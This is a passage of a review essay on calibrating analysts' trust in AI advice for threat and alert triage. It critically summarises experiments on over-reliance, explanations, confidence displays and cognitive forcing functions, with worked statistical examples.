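Whether an AI can be aware of anything is one of the most contentious parts of this debate. Stanton counts a gas analyser as aware only in the sense that it holds information relevant to the task. The National Academies likewise say that an AI's "self-awareness" means only that it can track its own performance and implies no consciousness. Schulze and colleagues plan to add such a system to their simulation. One model will learn to imitate people's classifications, and another will predict from the features of a case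 how reliable the first is likely to be.

Calibrating trust doesn't require answering the philosophical question. Researchers can compare the AI's inputs, label, confidence level and any forecast with the analyst's answers to the same questions. For example, they can pause a simulation, record the AI's forecast of where the cargo ship will be in ten minutes, ask the analyst for hers, and later compare both with where the ship went. Checking both against the truth is essential because the analyst and the AI may agree and both be wrong.

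### Agreement is not accuracy

Imagine that the analyst and the AI each judge whether ships are threats and are each right 80% of the time, on threats and harmless ships alike. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. There are only two possible answers, so they agree in all of these cases and in no others. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

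0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%

Now suppose they depend on a common data feed that misleads both of them in 15% of cases. To be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right in 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%, of the cases where the feed is sound. If their errors in those cases are independent, both are right in 0.85 × 0.94² ≈ 75% of all cases. Both are wrong in the 15% where the feed misleads them and in a further 0.3% where both err despite a sound feed. When they agree, they are now right only about 83% of the time.

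| In 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Faulty common feed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 753 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 153 |
| They disagree | 320 | 94 |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 83% |

With the faulty feed, the analyst and the AI agree in 91% of cases instead of 68%, but when they agree, the AI is barely more likely to be right than its overall rate of 80%. Measuring their shared awareness by how well their pictures match would therefore show a misleading improvement. The analyst's judgement is also a poor check on the AI, which makes 200 errors in either column. She disagrees with 160 of them when their errors are independent, but with only 47 when they share the feed.

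(The 94% is an average over all cases, and the base rate still matters. If only one ship in 500 is a threat, two independent judges of this quality who both say "threat" are right about 3% of the time.)

Separate instruments do not guarantee independent errors. Flight 447 had three airspeed sensors, and ice affected all of them. An enemy who plants false reports in a military feed can mislead both the analyst and the AI. The AI's verdict can also become a shared source of error if it anchors the analyst's judgement.

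An AI can also pick up people's biases in training. Schulze and colleagues collected their participants' judgements partly to train a planned AI. When participants misclassified a vessel, they tended to choose the less threatening category, and they recognised only 60% to 75% of the suspect vessels. An AI trained to imitate them could learn the same tendency, and would then reassure people about vessels they were already too ready to dismiss.

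Agreement between an analyst and an AI is most informative when they reach it from different evidence. Calling a cargo ship's last port is a better check on the AI than looking again at the radar track the AI has already used, even if the call is no more reliable than the radar.

### What only the analyst knows

An analyst who made that call would know something the AI doesn't. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematically what happens when a person has information that the system cannot observe. It compares delegation, in which a program decides whether the person or the AI will judge each case, with combination, in which both judge every case and a formula merges their answers.

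Private information is a serious problem for delegation. The program should hand a case to the analyst whenever she is more likely than the AI to be right, but it can estimate this only from the data it has. Suppose 100 ships look identical to the program, and the AI is right about 80 of them. The analyst has spoken to the port about 40 of the ships and is right about 38 of those. She has no extra information on the other 60 and is right about 36 of them. Her total of 74 is lower than the AI's, so the program gives every ship to the AI and the pair gets 80 right.

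If the program had data on the calls, it would assign her those 40 ships and leave the rest to the AI. She would get 38 right and the AI, if it is equally accurate on both groups, would get 48, for a total of 86. The figures are invented, but Nalisnick and colleagues show that such a loss is unavoidable whenever information the program lacks changes which of the two is more accurate. More data of the same kind won't remove it. The analyst could enter what she learned from the port, or she could be allowed to claim cases herself. To choose the right cases, she would need to know which evidence the AI lacks, so it would help if the AI displayed its reasons.

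Combining the analyst's answer with the AI's works better because her answer reflects some of her private knowledge. But the formula that merges the answers may receive only the word "harmless", without any information about whether she based it on a telephone call or a hunch. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, methods of this kind cannot preserve everything the person knew. Asking her how sure she is might help, but they avoid relying on that because people are generally poor at stating their confidence accurately.

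Merging goes wrong in a different way when the person and the AI have the same information. One method that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse assumes the two answers are independent given the truth. For two judges who are each 80% reliable, it gives the 94% calculated above. If both judges are reading the same faulty feed, the method counts the shared evidence twice and still gives 94%, although the true figure is 83%.

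Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on photographs that 145 people had labelled. They adjusted how well an image classifier's stated confidence matched its accuracy, then merged its answers with the human labels. The best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best merged predictions. They also tested images of skin lesions, using other programs to simulate doctors. There, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best merged result when the simulated doctor was given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but not when it was given the same image as the classifier. Improving an AI's confidence estimates may therefore help a team most reliably when the person brings different information, though this conclusion is tentative because the doctors were simulated.

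In most existing tools, the AI advises the analyst and she decides. Here too, a confidence figure can be accurate on average and still mislead someone who has information the AI lacks. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence that a ship is a threat. Two-thirds of those ships already worried the analyst, and the port had told her the rest were harmless. The AI might be right about 95% of the first group and only 50% of the second, so 80% would be too low for the first and far too high for the second. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, whose work inspired Nalisnick and colleagues, propose that an AI's confidence should also be accurate at each level of the person's own confidence. Developers would need to record how sure analysts were before they saw the AI's verdict, and then find out what each ship was really doing.

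## Does seeing the same evidence help analysts judge the AI's advice?

An analyst sometimes knows things the AI doesn't, but often the AI has processed logs or radar returns that she hasn't seen, and she has only its recommendation. Designers could put the AI's inputs on her screen so that she can judge what they mean for herself. She may then notice if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from sound evidence. But false evidence will probably mislead them both, as the faulty feed did in the earlier example.

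### Landing a probe on Mars

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this idea in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe or abort. The experiment had two phases, with 90 people in each. Those who did well enough in six practice rounds then made ten decisions, with no time limit.

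Some participants began each round with three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether these conditions were safe or risky, then saw the AI's assessment. Next, all participants saw the AI's proposed landing path, with six charts of measures such as speed and heating, and decided whether to go ahead. After they had decided, the AI gave its verdict on the landing, and they made a final decision.

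The study mainly compared people who never saw the conditions, people who saw them, and people who also had to answer a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Some participants in each group had to rate every chart as good, bad or "maybe".

In the first phase, the AI's verdict on the landing was always right. Before learning it, people who had seen the conditions reached the same verdict in about 80% to 95% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for those who had not (*p* = 0.0001). After learning it, every group agreed with it about 90% of the time, because those who had not seen the conditions changed their minds more often. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, an earlier paper on this phase, calls this a tendency to over-rely on the AI. However, these participants were making good use of the AI, not over-relying on it, because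 it was never wrong.

The second phase is more informative because the AI was right in only 60% of cases. It failed in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not reveal. People who had seen the conditions followed its wrong advice less often (*F*(2, 82) = 8.115, *p* = 0.0006). Their over-reliance rate fell towards 40%, so they still accepted a substantial share of its wrong advice. They also tended to accept more of the right advice.

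This test covered all three groups together, so it does not show whether asking people about the conditions worked better than just displaying them. Making people rate the charts had no significant effect on how often they followed wrong advice.

People who saw the conditions also learned whether the AI considered those conditions safe or risky, and the AI was always right about this. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from this extra advice rather than from the evidence. The AI also made mistakes only after it had read the conditions correctly, and shared evidence is best suited to revealing that kind of error.

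### More selective reliance without a change in trust

Across all ten decisions, seeing the conditions had no significant effect on how often people's final answers matched the AI's (*p* = 0.08). This is consistent with the main result, because people can follow more right advice and less wrong advice without changing how often they agree with the AI overall. The invented figures below show how.

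| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the conditions | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| With the conditions | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

How often people agree with an AI overall is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless measured shared situational awareness by how often people's judgments matched the AI's before it revealed its verdict. When the AI was always right, agreeing with it was the same as being right. When it was right 60% of the time, they treated 60% agreement as ideal, but a person could reach 60% by agreeing with the AI in a random 60% of cases.

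Srivastava and colleagues call agreement a "crude measure" and acknowledge that they could not directly measure the awareness of people who never saw the conditions. They infer from improved performance that shared awareness also improved, because high-performing teams have a common understanding of their work. This is close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of displaying information than about shared awareness.

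After working with the 60% AI, participants rated their trust in its capabilities on a scale from −3 to 3, and seeing the conditions made no significant difference (*p* = 0.48). The paper's discussion concludes that the information did not affect trust. Its abstract also states that the technique accurately calibrated people's trust, and the abstract of the journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, makes a similar claim, but the trust ratings don't support this.

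Those ratings could not have demonstrated calibration anyway. Participants gave them after all ten decisions, so they could not be used to tell whether trust rose and fell from case to case, and no point on the scale corresponds to being right 60% of the time. People's reliance did improve, becoming more selective. A participant who sees a dust storm over the landing site can abort without changing her general opinion of the AI.

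It is also unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to analysts. The participants were novices, and the researchers designed the AI's errors so that novices could detect them. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations. They also had to answer before seeing the AI's verdict, whereas an analyst often sees the verdict as soon as she opens an alert. If other alerts are waiting, she might never look at the evidence beside it.

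### Evidence about the case or an explanation of the verdict

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared two kinds of help on the same Mars task. One group saw the conditions before judging the landing. A second got a one-sentence explanation with the AI's verdict, which named two or three charts as the reason for the verdict. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. The analysis covered 180 people, but the data for the conditions-only group and the group with neither came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign all 180 people to the four groups.

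People with either kind of help made the correct decision about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for those with neither (*p* < 0.0001). No form of help was significantly better than another. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often their final decisions agreed with the AI's (*p* = 0.11).

Srivastava and Feigh conclude that seeing the conditions reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did. That is hard to reconcile with equal accuracy and equal agreement. Let *r* be the share of right recommendations that people follow and *w* the share of wrong ones. The AI was right 60% of the time and there were only two options, so

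agreement = 0.6*r* + 0.4*w*

accuracy = 0.6*r* + 0.4(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

*w* = (agreement − accuracy + 0.4) / 0.8

Two groups with the same agreement and accuracy must therefore have the same over-reliance rate. The tests may have missed slight differences between the groups, but these would allow only a modest difference in over-reliance.

Their conclusion rests on a measure they call "sway", which is how often people changed their first decision to match the AI's. It was slightly higher among people who had only the explanation. But sway includes changes towards right advice, which are improvements. The statistical test also compared all four groups at once, so it does not show that the conditions and the explanation had different effects. (The paper gives *p* < 0.0001 for this test, but the *F* value it reports, 3.469, corresponds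 to about 0.02.)

The paper also concludes that people who saw the conditions were better at identifying when the AI would fail. This is plausible because the AI failed in certain weather, which people given only an explanation never saw. But the experiment did not measure this ability directly, for example by asking participants to predict the AI's next mistake.

An explanation therefore did about as well as the conditions in this task, although the explanations were unusually easy to check. When the AI was wrong, its explanation pointed to charts on the same screen that were ambiguous or contradicted its verdict.

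### Showing more of the AI's reasoning

Other experiments have varied how much of its reasoning an AI displays, often using the three levels that Chen and colleagues proposed. In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles on missions. For each mission, an AI recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

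Every participant used three displays. The first showed only the plans, the second added the AI's reasons, and the third also stated what the AI was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports how often people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The last column combines those rates, given that the AI was right in five of the eight missions.

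| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% | About 55% | About 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | About 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | About 86% |

The over-reliance rate fell from about 45% to 19%, and people accepted more of the correct advice. They took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload. This is a strong result, since anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right only 62.5% of the time.

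Having information the AI had not properly taken into account may have helped participants. They received intelligence messages during the task, so a display of the AI's reasons could show them what its plan had left out. In the Mars task, by contrast, people and the AI had the same information.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. Bhaskara describes one by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy and an AI suggested route changes. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but the improvement largely disappeared when the AI also stated how old the fog report was. A report's age is useful in principle, since fog may have cleared, but the researchers thought stating it made the situation more ambiguous.

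Of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, only the one by Selkowitz and colleagues measured situational awareness. Participants understood a robot's reasoning and anticipated its future better when the display included predicted outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer reliably better than with the simpler displays.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which students had to choose between two uncrewed vehicles before a deadline. They compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. An AI recommended one vehicle and was right 80% of the time. The fuller display charted how the AI had scored each vehicle. If the AI had not accounted for heavy rain, for instance, the chart would have no rain symbol.

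In the first experiment, 73 students had 24 seconds for each decision. They accepted 92% of the right advice with the fuller display and 88% with the simpler one, but the fuller display did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. In the second experiment, 88 students had 30 seconds for each decision, and the pattern was the same. In a pooled analysis of these two experiments and four earlier ones with similar tasks, people with the fuller display on average decided faster, reported less workload and accepted more right advice. They trusted the AI more and were more inclined to agree with it, but did not reliably reject more of its errors.

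In these vehicle tasks, showing the AI's reasoning mainly reduced under-reliance. This helps when people tend to ignore good advice, but is less useful to an analyst whose most serious mistake would be to accept a wrong verdict of "harmless".

Several differences could explain why Mercado's participants rejected more wrong advice than these students did. Mercado's AI was wrong nearly twice as often, which may have kept people suspicious. Its errors also came from information outside its plan, whereas the students had to find a missing symbol or a wrong number in a chart before time ran out. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

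### When a verdict discourages looking

Evidence helps analysts only if they examine it, and a recommendation gives them a reason not to. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 142 students a similar vehicle task with and without recommendations. Some students also saw charts of the system's calculations, which sometimes contained errors. All students had 60 seconds for each decision, and those with charts then reported whether the information in the charts had been accurate.

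Students chose the right vehicle more often and decided faster when they had recommendations, but they were worse at noticing that the system's information was wrong. Students without a recommendation seem to have examined the charts more closely, but the charts significantly improved choices only when shown with a recommendation. An analyst might likewise make better decisions with the AI's recommendation but become less able to recognise when its information about the situation is wrong.

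A display of the AI's reasons can also lead people to check its advice less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay a small amount to verify the AI's advice with a calculator. Those with the fuller display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Perhaps the display made the advice look already checked.

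Some evidence suggests that professionals are affected too. In the working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Without the AI, the history improved their judgements most when it was most valuable. With the AI's predictions, this relationship reversed. The AI's advice therefore led them to make worse use of information that only they had.

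Offering the evidence on request may not help much either. Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose between the simpler and fuller displays in some missions, but having the choice did not improve their decisions. Although choosing the fuller display carried no penalty, they chose it only 39% of the time in the first experiment and 43% in the second, where nearly a quarter never opened it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions that looked difficult, but not for those in which a mistake would cost them more money.

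In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever participants' trust seemed inappropriate, a system told them to take their time and check the display carefully. These warnings did not make participants' use of the advice more accurate, but a fuller display did.

### The effort of using more evidence

In the Mars experiment with the 60% AI, people who saw the conditions reported more mental demand and effort, but not significantly more frustration. In the follow-up, both the conditions and the explanations increased mental demand compared with having neither. People with more information also took longer, mostly because they spent time rating charts. It is uncertain how much longer they took, because Srivastava and Feigh report that people without extra information spent roughly three seconds on the task, which seems too short for anyone to read six charts.

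In the vehicle experiments, however, a fuller display generally left workload unchanged or reduced it. This is probably because the Mars conditions were additional facts to interpret, whereas the vehicle charts did some of the arithmetic that participants would otherwise have done themselves. Charts like these save effort, but they can contain the AI's mistakes, so they are a weaker basis for an independent judgement than the original evidence.

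When Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 seconds instead of 25, a fuller display still improved their use of the advice, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit. Twelve seconds may be too short to make full use of the display.

The advisers in the Mars and vehicle experiments gave scripted answers. An analyst with a language model could ask it which log entries mattered or what would change its verdict, which might make the evidence quicker to use. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) introduces a related assistant, built on a language model, that gives people feedback as they gather evidence and decide when to stop. Quan and Chin note that AI support usually aims to improve the final decision, and that less is known about how to support the search without adding to people's mental load. Because their assistant helps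 with the search rather than recommending a verdict, it remains uncertain how far results from scripted advisers apply to an analyst questioning a language model about its advice.

The time spent reading evidence matters most when there are many alerts. In the earlier example, an analyst had 218 alerts, 18 of them real, and time for 96 five-minute checks in a shift. If she chose which alerts to check at random, she would find about eight attacks. If she instead spent 90 seconds reading the evidence behind every alert, that would take almost five and a half hours and leave time for only 30 full checks. To find more than eight attacks with those, she would have to pick alerts over three times as likely to be real as the average one. Good evidence might allow that, but if it improved her choices only slightly, she would find fewer attacks than by choosing at random.

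Background information that an analyst learns once would take much less effort. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) found that information about the AI and the task domain helped people decide which cases to hand to the AI, and improved their joint performance. In the Mars task, a briefing on the weather in which the AI failed might have provided much of the benefit of the three screens, although the commander would still have needed a weather report before each landing.

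## How do explanations and stated confidence change what analysts do?

Analysts who have no time to read an AI's evidence often get a confidence percentage or a one-sentence explanation with its recommendation. Either could help them decide which recommendations to doubt. But both also make a recommendation look better supported, so analysts may accept it more readily whether or not it is right.

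### What a confidence figure has to get right

An AI's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of the recommendations marked 80%, about 80% should be right, and the same should hold at 60% or 95%. (This is a property of the AI's figures. An analyst's trust can be calibrated even when the figures are not, provided she has learned to discount them.)

Suppose an AI marks 100 alerts as harmless with 90% confidence but is right about only 70 of them. Suppose also that missing an attack is five times as bad as escalating a harmless event (*f* = 1, *m* = 5). Under the cost rule, the analyst should escalate any alert with more than a one-in-six (about 17%) chance of being an attack.

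| | If the 90% were true | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the 100 alerts | 10 | 30 |
| Cost of dismissing them all | 50 | 150 |
| Cost of escalating them all | 90 | 70 |
| Best action without a check | Dismiss | Escalate |
| Most that checking one alert is worth | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If an analyst believes the figure, she dismisses all 100 alerts. She expects this to cost 50, but it costs 150, more than twice as much as escalating them all. She also skips any check that costs 0.6, even though it would have saved more than that.

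If a missed attack were a hundred times as harmful as a false escalation, the threshold for escalating would be about a 1% chance of an attack. An analyst who decides without checking should then escalate whether the chance is 10% or 30%, so the same overconfidence would not affect her decision. Overconfidence changes what she should do without checking only when the stated and true chances fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

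Developers can correct an overconfident AI by comparing its past confidence figures with what happened. If verdicts marked 90% have been right 70% of the time, the screen should show 70% instead. This takes many cases with known outcomes, because even a perfectly calibrated AI could easily be right on as few as 35 or as many as 45 of 50 verdicts marked 80%. Known outcomes are scarce when nobody investigates dismissed alerts. The correction also goes out of date when attackers change their methods. Even calibrated figures don't help the analyst choose which verdicts to check if every verdict has the same figure.

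People seldom notice when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Participants followed 41% of the wrong advice from the overconfident AI, compared with 28% from a well-calibrated one.

People also respond to confidence figures that carry no information. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right half the time at both high and low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They had no way of knowing that the figures were useless, although one clue was that the AI judged a claim false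 with 31% certainty. If a claim must be either true or false, a calibrated system that was only 31% sure of "false" would have answered "true".

### Evidence to check or a reason to agree

Suppose the AI marks the accountant's login as harmless because it came from a hotel where the accountant has a booking. The analyst can check this explanation by looking up the booking, which takes perhaps 20 seconds. If the AI writes that the login "is consistent with the user's normal behaviour", she has nothing specific to look up. She may still find it persuasive, because a system that gives reasons seems competent. If she never looks up the booking, the hotel explanation also works only as persuasion.

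An explanation works as evidence only if checking it is less work than solving the case. If checking the explanation for a login takes ten minutes and investigating the login also takes ten, an analyst with time to spare might as well investigate, and one without it will probably accept the AI's verdict.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this condition in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

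The highlighted path measurably reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side, but not in small or medium ones. Solving the largest mazes took far more effort than following a coloured line. When the AI instead described its path in words ("left, up, right"), the explanation was harder to check and did not reduce over-reliance in medium mazes. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, which fits the cost rule.

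Even when checking the AI's verdict takes less effort than solving the case, analysts may skip the check because accepting the verdict takes less effort still. A check is worth doing only if it can expose the error and takes less effort than the expected loss it prevents would justify. In the maze, checking could expose the AI's wrong paths because they always crossed a wall. But an explanation of a login can be accurate in every detail and still support the wrong verdict. For example, the accountant may really be staying at the hotel while a thief uses her laptop there.

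*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify an answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. This would account for many of the disappointing results in the field. Answers in alert triage are probably partly verifiable, since an analyst can quickly look up whether an address is on a list of known threats but not what the person using it intends.

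People can also read an AI's explanation instead of the evidence. Warren's participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% when the AI explained its verdict and 55% when it explained its uncertainty. The explanations had no measurable effect on reliance. The over-reliance rate was 36% without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, which may have made up for reading fewer documents. Participants also had up to five minutes for each claim.

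Expertise only partly protects against persuasive reasons. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of cases and the online workers in 76%. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

### Explanations in alert triage

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in simulated alert triage. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 alerts, four with each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

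One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave two or three sentences of reasons. A third, the counterfactual, described what would have changed the verdict. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the address had not been on a threat list. The hybrid showed the confidence bar and let people open the reasons.

| | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed first judgement |
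|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The hybrid and counterfactual explanations produced significantly more correct decisions than the confidence bar or the written reasons alone. The counterfactual may have helped because it named one fact that people could check, but it was the most tiring. According to Rajhans, some novices accepted the written reasons without questioning them.

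These results are preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, because only 24 people took part. Nobody saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the four styles was better than no explanation. The paper also doesn't report how often the AI was right, so the higher scores could mean that people rejected more bad advice or that they followed more good advice. The paper calls the 23% of judgements changed with the hybrid style "justified", but that figure includes every change, including any from right to wrong.

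Rajhans's paper also gives each style a score for "trust calibration", from 54 for the confidence bar to 78 for the hybrid. It attributes the questionnaire to "Schaffer & Barlow", who do not appear in its references. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about people and robots, has no scale by them. The closest match by name is Schaefer's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI*, on which people rate what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, supportive and so on. Nothing in the paper indicates that this scale was used. Readers can't interpret the scores without knowing the questions. Even a well-documented trust questionnaire would measure only how much people trust the AI, not whether that trust is calibrated.

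Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, provides much stronger evidence about professionals. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the AI in question. The trial had 167 security analysts, each of whom sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without the AI. Another group of 56 saw its verdict on each email and could open a short rationale. They were also told that its "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95%. (A third group got the emails in the AI's order of priority without knowing that an AI was involved.)

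The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added some. In each queue, one malicious email carried a "not malicious" verdict with a generic rationale that fitted it, and one harmless email carried a "malicious" verdict. As a result, 19 of the 20 "not malicious" verdicts and four of the five "malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched what the analysts had been told.

Analysts with the AI missed the wrongly cleared email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. They also cleared more of the harmless emails, at 86% compared with 65%. The two groups did not differ significantly on emails that the AI had marked malicious.

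The stated figures were accurate, so overconfidence cannot explain these misses. The analysts may have been behaving sensibly. They earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so unless they checked an email, they should have cleared it if it had less than a 20% chance of being malicious. Emails marked "not malicious" had a 5% chance of being malicious. Over the 20 emails with that verdict, the analysts with the AI would have earned about 18.5 points on average, compared with 15.7 for those working alone. But if catching a malicious email had been worth more than about 14 points, the analysts without the AI would have earned more. Many organisations would rate the harm from a missed attack well above that.

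The trial doesn't show how much the rationales contributed, because analysts saw them together with the verdicts and accuracy figures, and the AI also ordered the queue. But the false rationales contained nothing that obviously conflicted with the email, so checking them would rarely have revealed the error.

### Tying confidence to the cost of errors

A 12% chance that an alert is an attack may reassure an analyst who doesn't know that the escalation threshold is 9%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes displaying the corrected confidence figure, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation to escalate or close the alert based on how serious each kind of error would be.

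No people took part in the paper's simulation, and the researchers have not yet run their planned study of 25 students and 15 practitioners. The simulation also can't show how much correcting the figures helped, because the proposed display differed from the "misaligned" one in both its figures and its threshold for escalation.

The design's uncertainty label is also flawed. The design labels alerts as highly uncertain if their chance of being an attack is between 45% and 55%, and a safety rule escalates these alerts even if they fall below the escalation threshold. The paper's threshold is 9.1%, so these alerts are always above it and the rule has no effect. An alert at 9%, just below the threshold, gets the label "low uncertainty". The label would help analysts more if it marked alerts near the threshold, where a check is most useful.

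### Uncertainty within a language model's answer

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some much less reliable than others. A single confidence percentage doesn't show which ones, so more detailed confidence information might help people find the weak claims. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this idea on 192 online participants who had university degrees but no medical jobs. The participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding.

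One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into arguments for and against, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
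| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, but they seem to have accepted more of both its right and wrong answers. Half of its answers were wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

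The diagram of arguments mainly reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They checked less even though they were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without outside sources. Accuracy didn't suffer, but people who saw the diagram still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

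The displays differed in the source of their scores as well as their level of detail. The scores for the whole answer and for each argument came from prompting the model to rate its confidence, while the shading came from the probability of each word. A word can have a low probability because a synonym would have fitted equally well, so the shading may have pointed people to unusual wording rather than doubtful facts. The researchers also did not select answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty scores, since current models often give wrong answers high confidence scores. The experiment is therefore a fair test of these displays as a user might meet them today, but better estimates could produce different results.

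### Asking for the analyst's judgement first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. These originated in fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples from those fields.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of such designs with AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

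When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. People with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI chose correctly on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

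Accuracy across all the questions was about the same with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). Since the designs reduced over-reliance, people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Accepting some under-reliance in exchange for less over-reliance is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice.

They also made the system less pleasant to use. People rated it as significantly more complex, and their desire for frequent use fell from 3.78 to 3.62 out of 5, although that drop could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A security centre that chose tools based on analysts' preferences might therefore choose the ones that protect analysts least from the AI's mistakes.

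Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found in a study of 373 people that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. In the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first seemed to reduce the effect of a timer but did not make people rely on the AI less.

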